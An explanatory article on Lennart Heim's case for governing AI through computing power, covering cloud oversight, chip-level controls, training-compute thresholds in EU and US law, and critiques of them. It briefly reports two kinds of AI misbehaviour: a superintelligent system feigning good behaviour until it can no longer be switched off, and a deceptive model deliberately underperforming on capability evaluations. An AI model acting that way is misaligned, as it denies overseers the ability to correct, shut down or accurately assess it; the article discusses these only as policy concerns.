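# Lennart Heim's views on AI risk and on computing power as a lever for safety

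## Who is Lennart Heim, and why does he think computing power can be governed?

Lennart Heim is a computer engineer turned policy researcher. He studies compute governance, the use of computing power to steer AI. A government or company can do this by finding out who holds the chips, influencing who gets them, or cutting off access. He argues that chips are easier to see, count and withhold than anything else that goes into an advanced AI system, but he has never argued that controlling them would be enough to make AI safe.

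Heim studied at RWTH Aachen in Germany and ETH Zürich in Switzerland, according to the OECD's profile *Lennart Heim*. By October 2021 he was writing a four-part series on compute for the Effective Altruism Forum, which includes Heim (2021), *Compute governance and conclusions*. He worked with Epoch, a group that measures trends in AI, and led compute work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*. At RAND, an American policy research organisation, he led compute research in the Technology and Security Policy Center and was a professor at RAND's graduate school, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*. By April 2026 his profile on X listed RAND, GovAI and Epoch as former employers.

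### The units

Compute means the computing power that people use to build or run AI, and by extension the hardware that supplies it. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these a chip can do each second. Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model, so it relates to FLOP/s as litres relate to litres per second.

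Compute matters to policy because of scaling laws, measured regularities that link more training compute to lower prediction error. These led developers to spend more on compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues put the growth in training compute for leading systems at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, or one doubling every five and a half months. Under Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip manufacturing, the number of transistors on a chip doubles only about every two years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

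### What he worries about

Heim set out his case at length in June 2023, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). The host, Rob Wiblin, sorted the dangers of AI into three categories. In misalignment, an AI system has goals at odds with those of its makers or of humanity. In misuse, the system does what its operator asks, but the request is harmful. In the third category, which Wiblin had no name for, AI brings about so much science, war and upheaval each year that institutions cannot keep up. Heim suggested "structural risks", meaning how AI reshapes incentives and institutions and how they shape AI in turn. He said that ten years of labour done in one year would change everything, not necessarily for the worse, but that existing institutions were not adapted to it.

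When Wiblin guessed that Heim worked mainly on misuse, Heim said he would not put it that way. If a government keeps chips from some group, that group cannot misuse them. The same group may also be careless about safety, and so more likely to build a misaligned system. Withholding chips also slows things down a little, which helps with the structural problem. Heim preferred to stay agnostic about which danger a policy addressed. He asked whether a proposal would still help with much more capable systems, and whether a regulator could tighten it gradually as they arrived.

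Heim acknowledged that this breadth makes compute a blunt tool. He also told Wiblin and Harris that he had changed his mind about how much it could do. People used to describe compute governance as a complete regime that would solve the problem, but by 2023 he thought of it as one component. A rule might identify every developer who trains above a certain amount of compute, but somebody else has to work out what those developers should do.

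Heim was already discussing national rivalry in 2023, though he said he had been drawn into questions about China because they were about chips. He said he was no China expert and would have preferred treaties to export controls. His published biographies don't show a turn towards national competition after he moved to RAND. Lawfare, when he was at GovAI, and Just Security, when he was at RAND, describe his research in almost identical words, and both emphasize "security implications". This is thin evidence, since people reuse their biographies.

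### From chips to AI systems

Heim's argument starts from the inputs to a trained model. Policy researchers usually count three, known as the AI triad: data, algorithms and compute. Heim leaves skilled people off the list because they contribute through the other inputs, by producing better algorithms and data and making better use of chips. A government that can control an input every advanced model needs has some control over which models get made.

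Algorithms are hard to govern because they are ideas written as code, and anyone who gets the file can copy it in a moment. Data is bulkier, but it can be copied too, and much of it is on the open web, where a rival can collect it independently. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that its owner can refuse to sell or rent out, and while it is busy with one job it cannot do another. Heim calls this property excludability.

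Heim also argues that computing power is easier to quantify than algorithms or data. Nobody has a good measure of how much better one algorithm is than another, and breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are hard to predict. Data can be measured in gigabytes, but a gigabyte of Wikipedia is worth more to a developer than a gigabyte of Reddit, and there is no agreed scale of quality. By contrast, counting chips and looking up their speed gives an upper limit on what their owner could have computed. Heim concedes that this is a simplification, since chips differ in more than speed, but his comparative claim is hard to dispute.

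*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the longest statement of the case. It has nineteen authors, and Heim was one of three corresponding authors. It adds detectability to the list, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity and is difficult to hide.

The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that matter for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Heim put TSMC's share of all cutting-edge chips at about 90%. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wants to influence the world's supply of AI chips therefore has to deal with only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and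 Japan.

Heim, talking to Wiblin and Harris, set the concentrated supply chain apart from compute's other properties, though many advocates would put it first. He called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, and the concentrated supply chain a "state of affairs" that is convenient and unlikely to change soon, because the chips are so hard to make, but not guaranteed. The distinction matters for how long the argument lasts. If a second chip industry grew up outside the reach of Washington and its allies, chips could still be counted and their owners could still withhold them, but a few friendly governments could no longer control access for the whole world. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, reported in November 2026 that China was pushing harder for self-reliance in response to American restrictions, which could help create such an industry.

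This shows only that a government can control chips. To conclude that it can also govern AI, Heim needs a further premise, which he states openly, that systems trained with more compute are more capable. As long as that holds, whoever governs large amounts of compute governs the most capable systems. He told Wiblin and Harris that he would have a hard time governing anything if somebody found a successor to the transformer that let anyone train GPT-4, then the leading model, on a smartphone. He said developers will always need some compute. The open questions are how much they will need and how concentrated it has to be. In 2023 he estimated that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a model like GPT-4. Every year, efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to train such a model, which works against that concentration.

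Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis is tilted towards finding compute important, because it focuses on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks and needs an unusual amount of compute. They defend this focus on the ground that deep learning dominates the field. They accept that a small, specialised model, such as one for military use, could be dangerous with very little compute, so chip-based rules would miss it.

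### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

In the interview, Heim said compute could give governments knowledge, let them distribute resources, and help them enforce rules. The 2024 report uses the same three categories but calls them visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what AI systems. In a mild version, analysts estimate a company's or country's AI abilities from public information about its chips. Stronger versions would require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, or set up an international registry of AI chips.

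Allocation means changing who gets to build AI. Heim's example was the American and British schemes that give university researchers computing time. He favoured them because he thought the large companies needed some counterweight. Sastry and colleagues also discuss much bigger steps under this heading, such as changing the overall pace of AI progress or pooling chips in a joint international project.

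A government can enforce its rules by denying a reckless developer any chips. A more speculative idea is to build chips that physically cannot link up with thousands of others, so that nobody can use them to train the largest models. Another is to require the consent of several parties for a risky training run.

The report does not recommend this whole list. Its authors say they differ widely over which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, so an item's presence on the list does not show that Heim himself proposes it. They also say that some of the mechanisms are already in trials, while others still need basic research.

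### The cloud as a checkpoint

The scheme most resembles ordinary administration when it deals with cloud providers, which own large data centres and rent out computing time. In 2023 most leading AI developers either were cloud providers or had partnered with one, so a regulator could go to the providers instead of finding every developer.

Landlords know surprisingly little about their tenants. Netflix runs on Amazon's servers although Amazon sells a competing video service, and Heim pointed out that this works only because Netflix trusts Amazon not to look inside. What the provider does know, because it has to send a bill, is how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. Heim thinks that "already gets you a long way", and a rough calculation shows why. The most a customer can have computed is

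number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of use.

Heim suggested that somebody should start asking questions when a user reaches about the scale of 5,000 chips for six months. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the time, is rated at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and six months is about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, so 5,000 A100s running at their rated speed would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so the true figure would be nearer 10^25, roughly what it took to train GPT-4.

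The calculation can rule out a large training run much more reliably than it can confirm one. A customer who never rented enough chips cannot have trained a model that large on them, and the provider can establish this without reading the customer's code. A customer who did rent enough may have trained one big model, trained ten small ones, or run a finished model for its users. The bill looks the same in each case, so someone has to ask the customer or inspect what the chips were running to find out which it was.

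Heim wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, voluntary at first and perhaps compulsory later. He thought this was manageable because fewer than a hundred organisations in the world, and probably fewer than thirty, were then ordering over a thousand chips for months at a time. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which GovAI's page *Lennart Heim* lists among his publications, develops the idea and sets out several roles for compute providers, including keeping records for policymakers and securing AI systems against attack.

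Cloud computing also makes it possible to intervene after a model has been trained. Heim noted that most AI compute goes on inference, or running finished models. If one of those models were behind a large disinformation campaign, he wanted the police to be able to contact the provider directly, since the provider would know the customer's identity and could switch the system off. Wiblin noted that this could stop a misused or malfunctioning model, but that a superintelligent system with its own goals would expect to be switched off and would behave well until switching it off no longer worked.

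Renting out chips gives more control than selling them, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while a seller has little hold over a chip once it has left the country. Heim extended this idea to an international "compute bank", modelled on proposals for a shared bank of nuclear fuel. Developers could avoid domestic rules by training abroad, so he suggested letting chips go only to countries that would enforce the same rules. For some years, American policy allowed Chinese companies to rent time in other countries on advanced Nvidia chips that they could not legally buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes the rule meant to close this loophole.

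### Rules built into the chip

A more ambitious idea is to build the rules into the hardware. A chip might keep a tamper-proof record of its work, or block the training of a large model unless someone enters an unlocking code. If Nvidia or TSMC could be persuaded to include such a feature, most of the world's AI chips would have it. Ordinary products such as the iPhone already have similar restrictions. An iPhone runs only software that Apple approves, and its fingerprint reader works only with the phone it came in.

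Heim thinks policymakers are too fond of hardware solutions. He told Wiblin and Harris that they "just always love hardware" and that he has to tell them it is not secure. His example is Nvidia's attempt to stop people from using its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, at a time when miners were buying up the supply. Nvidia's engineers knew exactly which calculation miners ran and wrote the card's built-in software to recognise it and slow it down. The limit held for a while, but then Nvidia accidentally released a version without it, hackers stole some of the company's source code, and users eventually got round the limit.

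Heim drew two lessons from Nvidia's attempt to limit Ethereum mining on its cards. The first is that AI training would be harder to detect than Ethereum mining. Nvidia had to look for only a single, fixed calculation, whereas training runs vary with the size and design of the model, nobody knows what they will look like in five years, and a developer could disguise them. The second is that failure would matter more for AI, because a card regains its full power once its limit is removed. If the United States sold China powerful chips because they had a built-in restriction, and Chinese engineers removed it, the restriction would have been worthless. Heim thinks that "everything eventually gets broken" and that the only question is the cost, which a state may be willing to pay.

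He did not give up on the idea, but wanted designers to reuse proven security methods and inspectors to check, remotely or on site, that a mechanism was still in place. He also thought such features would be safer in a cloud data centre, where customers never touch the chip and the provider can wipe and reset it after each rental. The difficulties he described remain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, and the privacy of the chips' owners as open challenges. Lawmakers have meanwhile proposed a simpler measure. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026 according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Checking where a chip is avoids the problem of recognising what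 it is doing, but does not address tampering.

### Privacy and concentrated power

A system that lets a government see who computes what, and cut off their access, carries risks of its own. In an essay for Lawfare, Heim and two of his co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, called compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could serve safety but could also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They added that "some things are better ungoverned". Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance.

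Heim's first reply is that the chips he wants to govern are probably less than 1% of all chips. He told Wiblin and Harris that he has no interest in anyone's phone or gaming computer, or even in a few hundred AI chips. When Wiblin asked about computing power, Heim acknowledged that the share he wants to govern is larger by that measure, because these chips are so much faster. This is a good answer to the fear that a government would monitor every laptop, but it doesn't address the worry about concentrated power. If a tiny share of the world's chips produces the most capable AI, whoever controls those chips has a great deal of power, and their small number makes control easier to seize. Heim's reply also doesn't answer a complaint Wiblin passed on from Silicon Valley, that large AI companies would use licensing to lock out smaller rivals.

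The report also proposes five guardrails. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and they should develop and use oversight methods that protect privacy. They should control compute before any harm has happened only where the risk justifies it. They should also periodically review which technologies they control, and include both substantive and procedural safeguards in every measure.

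A legislature could write the rule about small-scale computing now, although it would have to keep adjusting the threshold as chips improve. The privacy rule depends partly on technology that does not exist yet. A provider's bill reveals little about a customer, which protects privacy but also leaves the regulator unsure what the customer did, as the case of the 5,000 rented chips shows. Sastry and colleagues say that methods for revealing more without exposing secrets still need research. The report relies mainly on procedure to guard against concentrated power, and procedure protects people only where courts and legislatures can hold a government to it. The authoritarian governments that the Lawfare essay warns about could adopt the monitoring without the safeguards.

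## What can a training-compute threshold tell a regulator?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a model's developer. Heim made his main case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written with Leonie Koessler, a colleague at GovAI. They argue that a threshold should serve as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess the risks. The required safeguards would then depend on the test results, not on the amount of compute.

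This follows a general rule that the worse a metric tracks risk, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Notifying a regulator about a harmless model wastes a little paperwork, but banning one because of its size could waste much more. Heim and Koessler do allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as strong cybersecurity during training, provided the developer can drop them if tests show the model is safe. They point out that other regulators already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose, without assuming that every large platform does harm.

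They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A hiring tool can discriminate whatever its size, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

### What 10^25 operations takes

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. To give a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler take one Nvidia A100 chip, with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and run it for a week:

3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

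One chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 at that speed. Real runs are slower, so suppose the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. Ten thousand A100s would then perform

10,000 × 1.9 × 10^20 × 0.4 ≈ 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP per week,

and would reach 10^25 in about 13 weeks. The same cluster would need two and a half years to reach 10^26, the line in several American laws, so a developer aiming for that would buy more chips or faster ones.

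Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. These figures assume a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. A developer would not spend that much by accident and will have worked out the size of the run before starting it.

### Why they chose compute

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute a suitable basis for a regulatory threshold. The most important, and by their own account perhaps the most controversial, is that compute tracks risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater capability, which raises the stakes of both misuse and misalignment. More people will also rely on a more capable model, so its failures will harm more people.

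The remaining features of compute make a threshold practical to administer. Compute is easy to measure, because a developer can calculate it from the model's design and amount of training data, or from records of chip use. Developers can also estimate it before training, so a regulator can ask for precautions during the run. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts students and small firms. The threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer could train a model to fail a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect.

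The sixth feature is that outsiders, such as cloud providers, can check the figure, though this mostly hasn't happened yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the existing rules rely on figures developers report about themselves, and that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify them. A cloud provider's billing records cover only its own services, so they miss runs in a company's own data centres and don't show the full size of a run spread over several providers.

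### The laws that use thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first big American threshold. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Their developers had to tell the government about their plans, describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Heim and Koessler read the general threshold as an attempt to catch models beyond the frontier of the time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed it by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it may never have applied to any general-purpose model.

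The EU AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at the level of 2024's frontier models, and the threshold was still 10^25 when Ansari described it in April 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users, and can change the threshold.

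Heim and Koessler thought this came close to their own scheme. Their one reservation was that the duties to reduce risk and keep the model secure might seem to follow from compute alone. They hoped the codes of practice, which spell out the duties, would tie specific safeguards to evaluation results.

California took two attempts to put a training-compute threshold into law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he asked whether a law should consider cost and computation at all, or should evaluate a system's actual risks. He then commissioned an expert review, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary". It advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the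 threshold's value.

SB 53, a milder transparency law, followed in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26, and it counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. New York's RAISE Act used the same figure when the state legislature passed it in 2025.

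By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California is still working out how to apply its law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state has to make. Congress could suspend much of this state legislation. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would put duties on large developers nationally and bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development.

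### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so a fixed number of operations is a poor guide to danger and may soon be obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that many techniques greatly improve a model but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to the count of training operations.

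Heim and Koessler, who revised their paper the following month, grant much of this. They describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but none of the three links is perfect. Some abilities get worse for a while as models grow, and others seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" and cite Hooker in support.

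They disagree with her about the implications. They think she treats the threshold as a judgment of how dangerous a model is, whereas the actual laws mostly use it to decide who has to answer questions, and a crude proxy can be good enough for that.

This reply is good when the filter catches a harmless model, because the developer can show that with some tests and loses only some time and money. It is much weaker when the filter misses a risky model, which Heim and Koessler acknowledge a high threshold may do. Nobody has to test a model below the line, so the later, more accurate stages can't correct the mistake. The EU's power to designate models below its line is a partial remedy, but the Commission first has to notice them.

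The 10^26-operation threshold has already missed some frontier models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that reliance on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold, but Hooker was right that one set in 2023 could miss some of the most capable models within a few years. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, which shows how little they can check without access to the company's records.

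### Other things a law could measure

If compute is a crude proxy, a regulator might prefer to measure the danger more directly. Heim and Koessler considered ten other metrics and gave each a provisional rating. Their ratings for training compute and the four most serious alternatives were as follows.

| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Outsiders can check |
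|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements. Compute gets no better than a medium rating for tracking risk. Its advantages are all in the other columns, so the case for using it is administrative.

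Risk estimates measure what a regulator wants to limit, but they are hard to make for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can base such a figure on decades of data, while AI developers have very little history to draw on and must account for a vast number of ways for things to go wrong. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose which abilities would be too dangerous, and then test mainly for those abilities.

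Capability evaluations are the second stage of Heim and Koessler's scheme. They would make a poor first stage because they can only be run on a trained model, which someone may already have stolen or misused. A tester can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, since a slightly different prompt may reveal it. A company might also choose easy tests, and a deceptive model might deliberately underperform.

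Effective compute is meant to adjust the count of training operations for better methods. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to get the same performance, so a model trained with an efficient new technique gets a higher figure than its raw operation count. California's legislators came close to writing this into law. An early version of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But somebody has to choose the measure of performance. If the measure is prediction error, effective compute is little better than raw compute as a guide to real-world danger, and if regulators use a set of tests instead, the company can game them. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet, though they found it promising enough to call for more research.

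The number of users is a good guide to how much harm an unreliable product might do. But nobody knows that number before release, and it doesn't indicate how much harm a model stolen from the laboratory could do. Heim and Koessler suggest using it alongside compute to catch popular models that the compute threshold misses.

### Counting what comes after pre-training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, by far the largest stage when Heim and Koessler wrote, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. But EU lawmakers had already included fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total, in a recital to the AI Act.

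They gave three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. The scaling laws that justify a threshold describe pre-training compute, so there was no evidence for adding anything else. Post-training compute was also too small to matter, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. And it was impractical to measure, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each would have to report a new total.

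The claim about size has held up least well. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much compute three of them had used for reinforcement learning, as a share of their pre-training compute. The share was about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and under 0.01% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning. The two low figures may be misleading, since both models had first learned from worked solutions written by other reasoning models, and so benefited from the training of those models.

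Epoch AI expected reasoning training's share of training compute to rise fast. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier, and at that pace reasoning training would match the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on it. By Epoch AI's conversion of dollars to operations, that spending would put this stage alone above 10^26 operations. AI companies generally keep these numbers secret, so the share in the leading models of 2026 is unknown.

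Counting post-training compute changes little in law when it adds only a modest share to the total. If post-training takes 20% as much compute as pre-training, counting it brings a model over the EU's threshold only if pre-training took between 8.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 3.6 × 10^24, stays below the threshold either way.

The more serious problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one used for pre-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss, the prediction error of the raw model, does not reflect the reinforcement-learning stage. According to figures from that article, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5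 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137, well below o3's 149. Heim and Koessler had expected that post-training was unlikely to lift a model above others with much more pre-training, but it seems to have done so here.

Their practical objection still holds for outside companies that adapt someone else's model, but not for the original developer, which runs its own reinforcement learning on its own chips before release and knows how much compute it used. The sensible rule is to count all the compute the developer uses before release and leave out small later changes. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed something similar for the American order, which was unclear about this. They found a measurable gain in general performance when fine-tuning reached about 15% of the original training compute, so they would have counted fine-tuning above that level, which DeepSeek-R1 would have passed.

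### Staying under the line

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe ways to build a stronger model without a large training run. These qualify the claim that compute is hard to circumvent. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, and they estimate that this and related forms of reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. A developer could then use 2 × 10^24 operations to get a model that would otherwise have taken 2 × 10^25, which is twice the EU's threshold. Model expansion, in which the developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, saves between 20% and 76% of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to adjust their compute counts for both techniques. A developer can also give a smaller model more computing time when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a threat to the whole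 approach of regulating by training compute.

Heim and Koessler would answer that these are mostly ordinary engineering, not evasion. That may be true of the motive, but the regulator still misses the model. Each correction to the count also makes compute a better measure of ability but harder to administer. For example, a cloud provider can't use a bill to confirm a total that includes estimated savings from distillation.

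Lowering the threshold is simpler. Heim and Koessler suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. A regulator worried about models at 10^26 who followed this advice would have set the threshold at 10^25. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, although it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most rivals'. Counting post-training compute would not have been enough, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 even with it included, according to a company statement relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

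However, a lower threshold covers more companies. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to be above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Ansari cites some researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 for similar reasons. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 as frontier models. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a 10^25 training run cost about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the amount of compute a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years.

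## Do efficiency gains make compute thresholds obsolete?

Cheaper chips and better training methods both weaken compute thresholds over time. Better methods let the same number of operations produce a more capable model each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines both trends in one quantity, compute efficiency, which relates the money a developer spends on training compute to the performance of the resulting model. Konstantin Pilz and Heim contributed equally to the paper, and they credit many of its ideas to an earlier analysis of what happens when AI needs less data.

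### The access effect and the performance effect

The model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars, which buy a budget of b operations, and that budget produces a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms, both of which improve over time. Performance is something a developer can measure directly, such as prediction error. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly once performance passes some level.

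The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year. The same improvements cause both effects, so the leading developer benefits as well as those behind it.

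Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, all three get better models, but the big spender reaches the capability first because it started closest. The smaller company follows, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the big spender's models have capabilities that neither of the others can match. The same order should hold for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems.

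There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. Similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. A leader can also have a dangerous capability without noticing it. Where better performance stops being useful, the followers catch up. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so spending more on that problem now brings little gain.

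### How fast a threshold slips

A fixed threshold therefore stops corresponding to any particular capability, and how soon this matters depends on the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

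a year later. After some 15 months it would take fewer than 10^25, so a developer could reproduce a model that had been at the American threshold and stay below the European one.

Other estimates are much lower. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models, apart from the transformer, have come to less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

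| Estimate | Gain per year | 10^26 operations become, after a year | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| Image recognition, in Pilz and colleagues | 2.5× | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2½ years |
| Core algorithm only, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3× | 7.7 × 10^25 | nearly 9 years |

These figures measure different things. The lowest covers only one of the five categories of progress that its source identifies, but a regulator has to consider the combined effect of all five. The sixfold estimate is probably more relevant to a threshold on general-purpose models, though it may not be constant.

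The last column also roughly measures how much warning society gets. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and budgets stay the same, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a new capability about 15 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth reaches it after about 31 months. Faster efficiency gains shorten this warning at the same rate as they loosen the threshold.

Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this interval to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread. Leading developers would test their models for these capabilities and share what they find. Some of the defences have little to do with AI. For example, if a model can help design a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

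In practice, budgets don't stay the same. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase at the leading companies. Those companies have stopped publishing their best methods, which also lengthens their lead. But a developer that releases a model's weights gives everyone the capability at once, and a thief who steals them needs no training compute. The warning time could therefore be much longer than 15 months, or there could be no warning.

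### Moving the threshold down or up

Heim and Koessler say that lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve would keep it tied to a given level of capability. But they treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, because regulators care about risk, and the same capability can become less risky. Defenders may turn out to gain more from AI than attackers do, or institutions may get better at handling attacks and failures. If society adapts quickly enough, the threshold could stay where it is or even rise.

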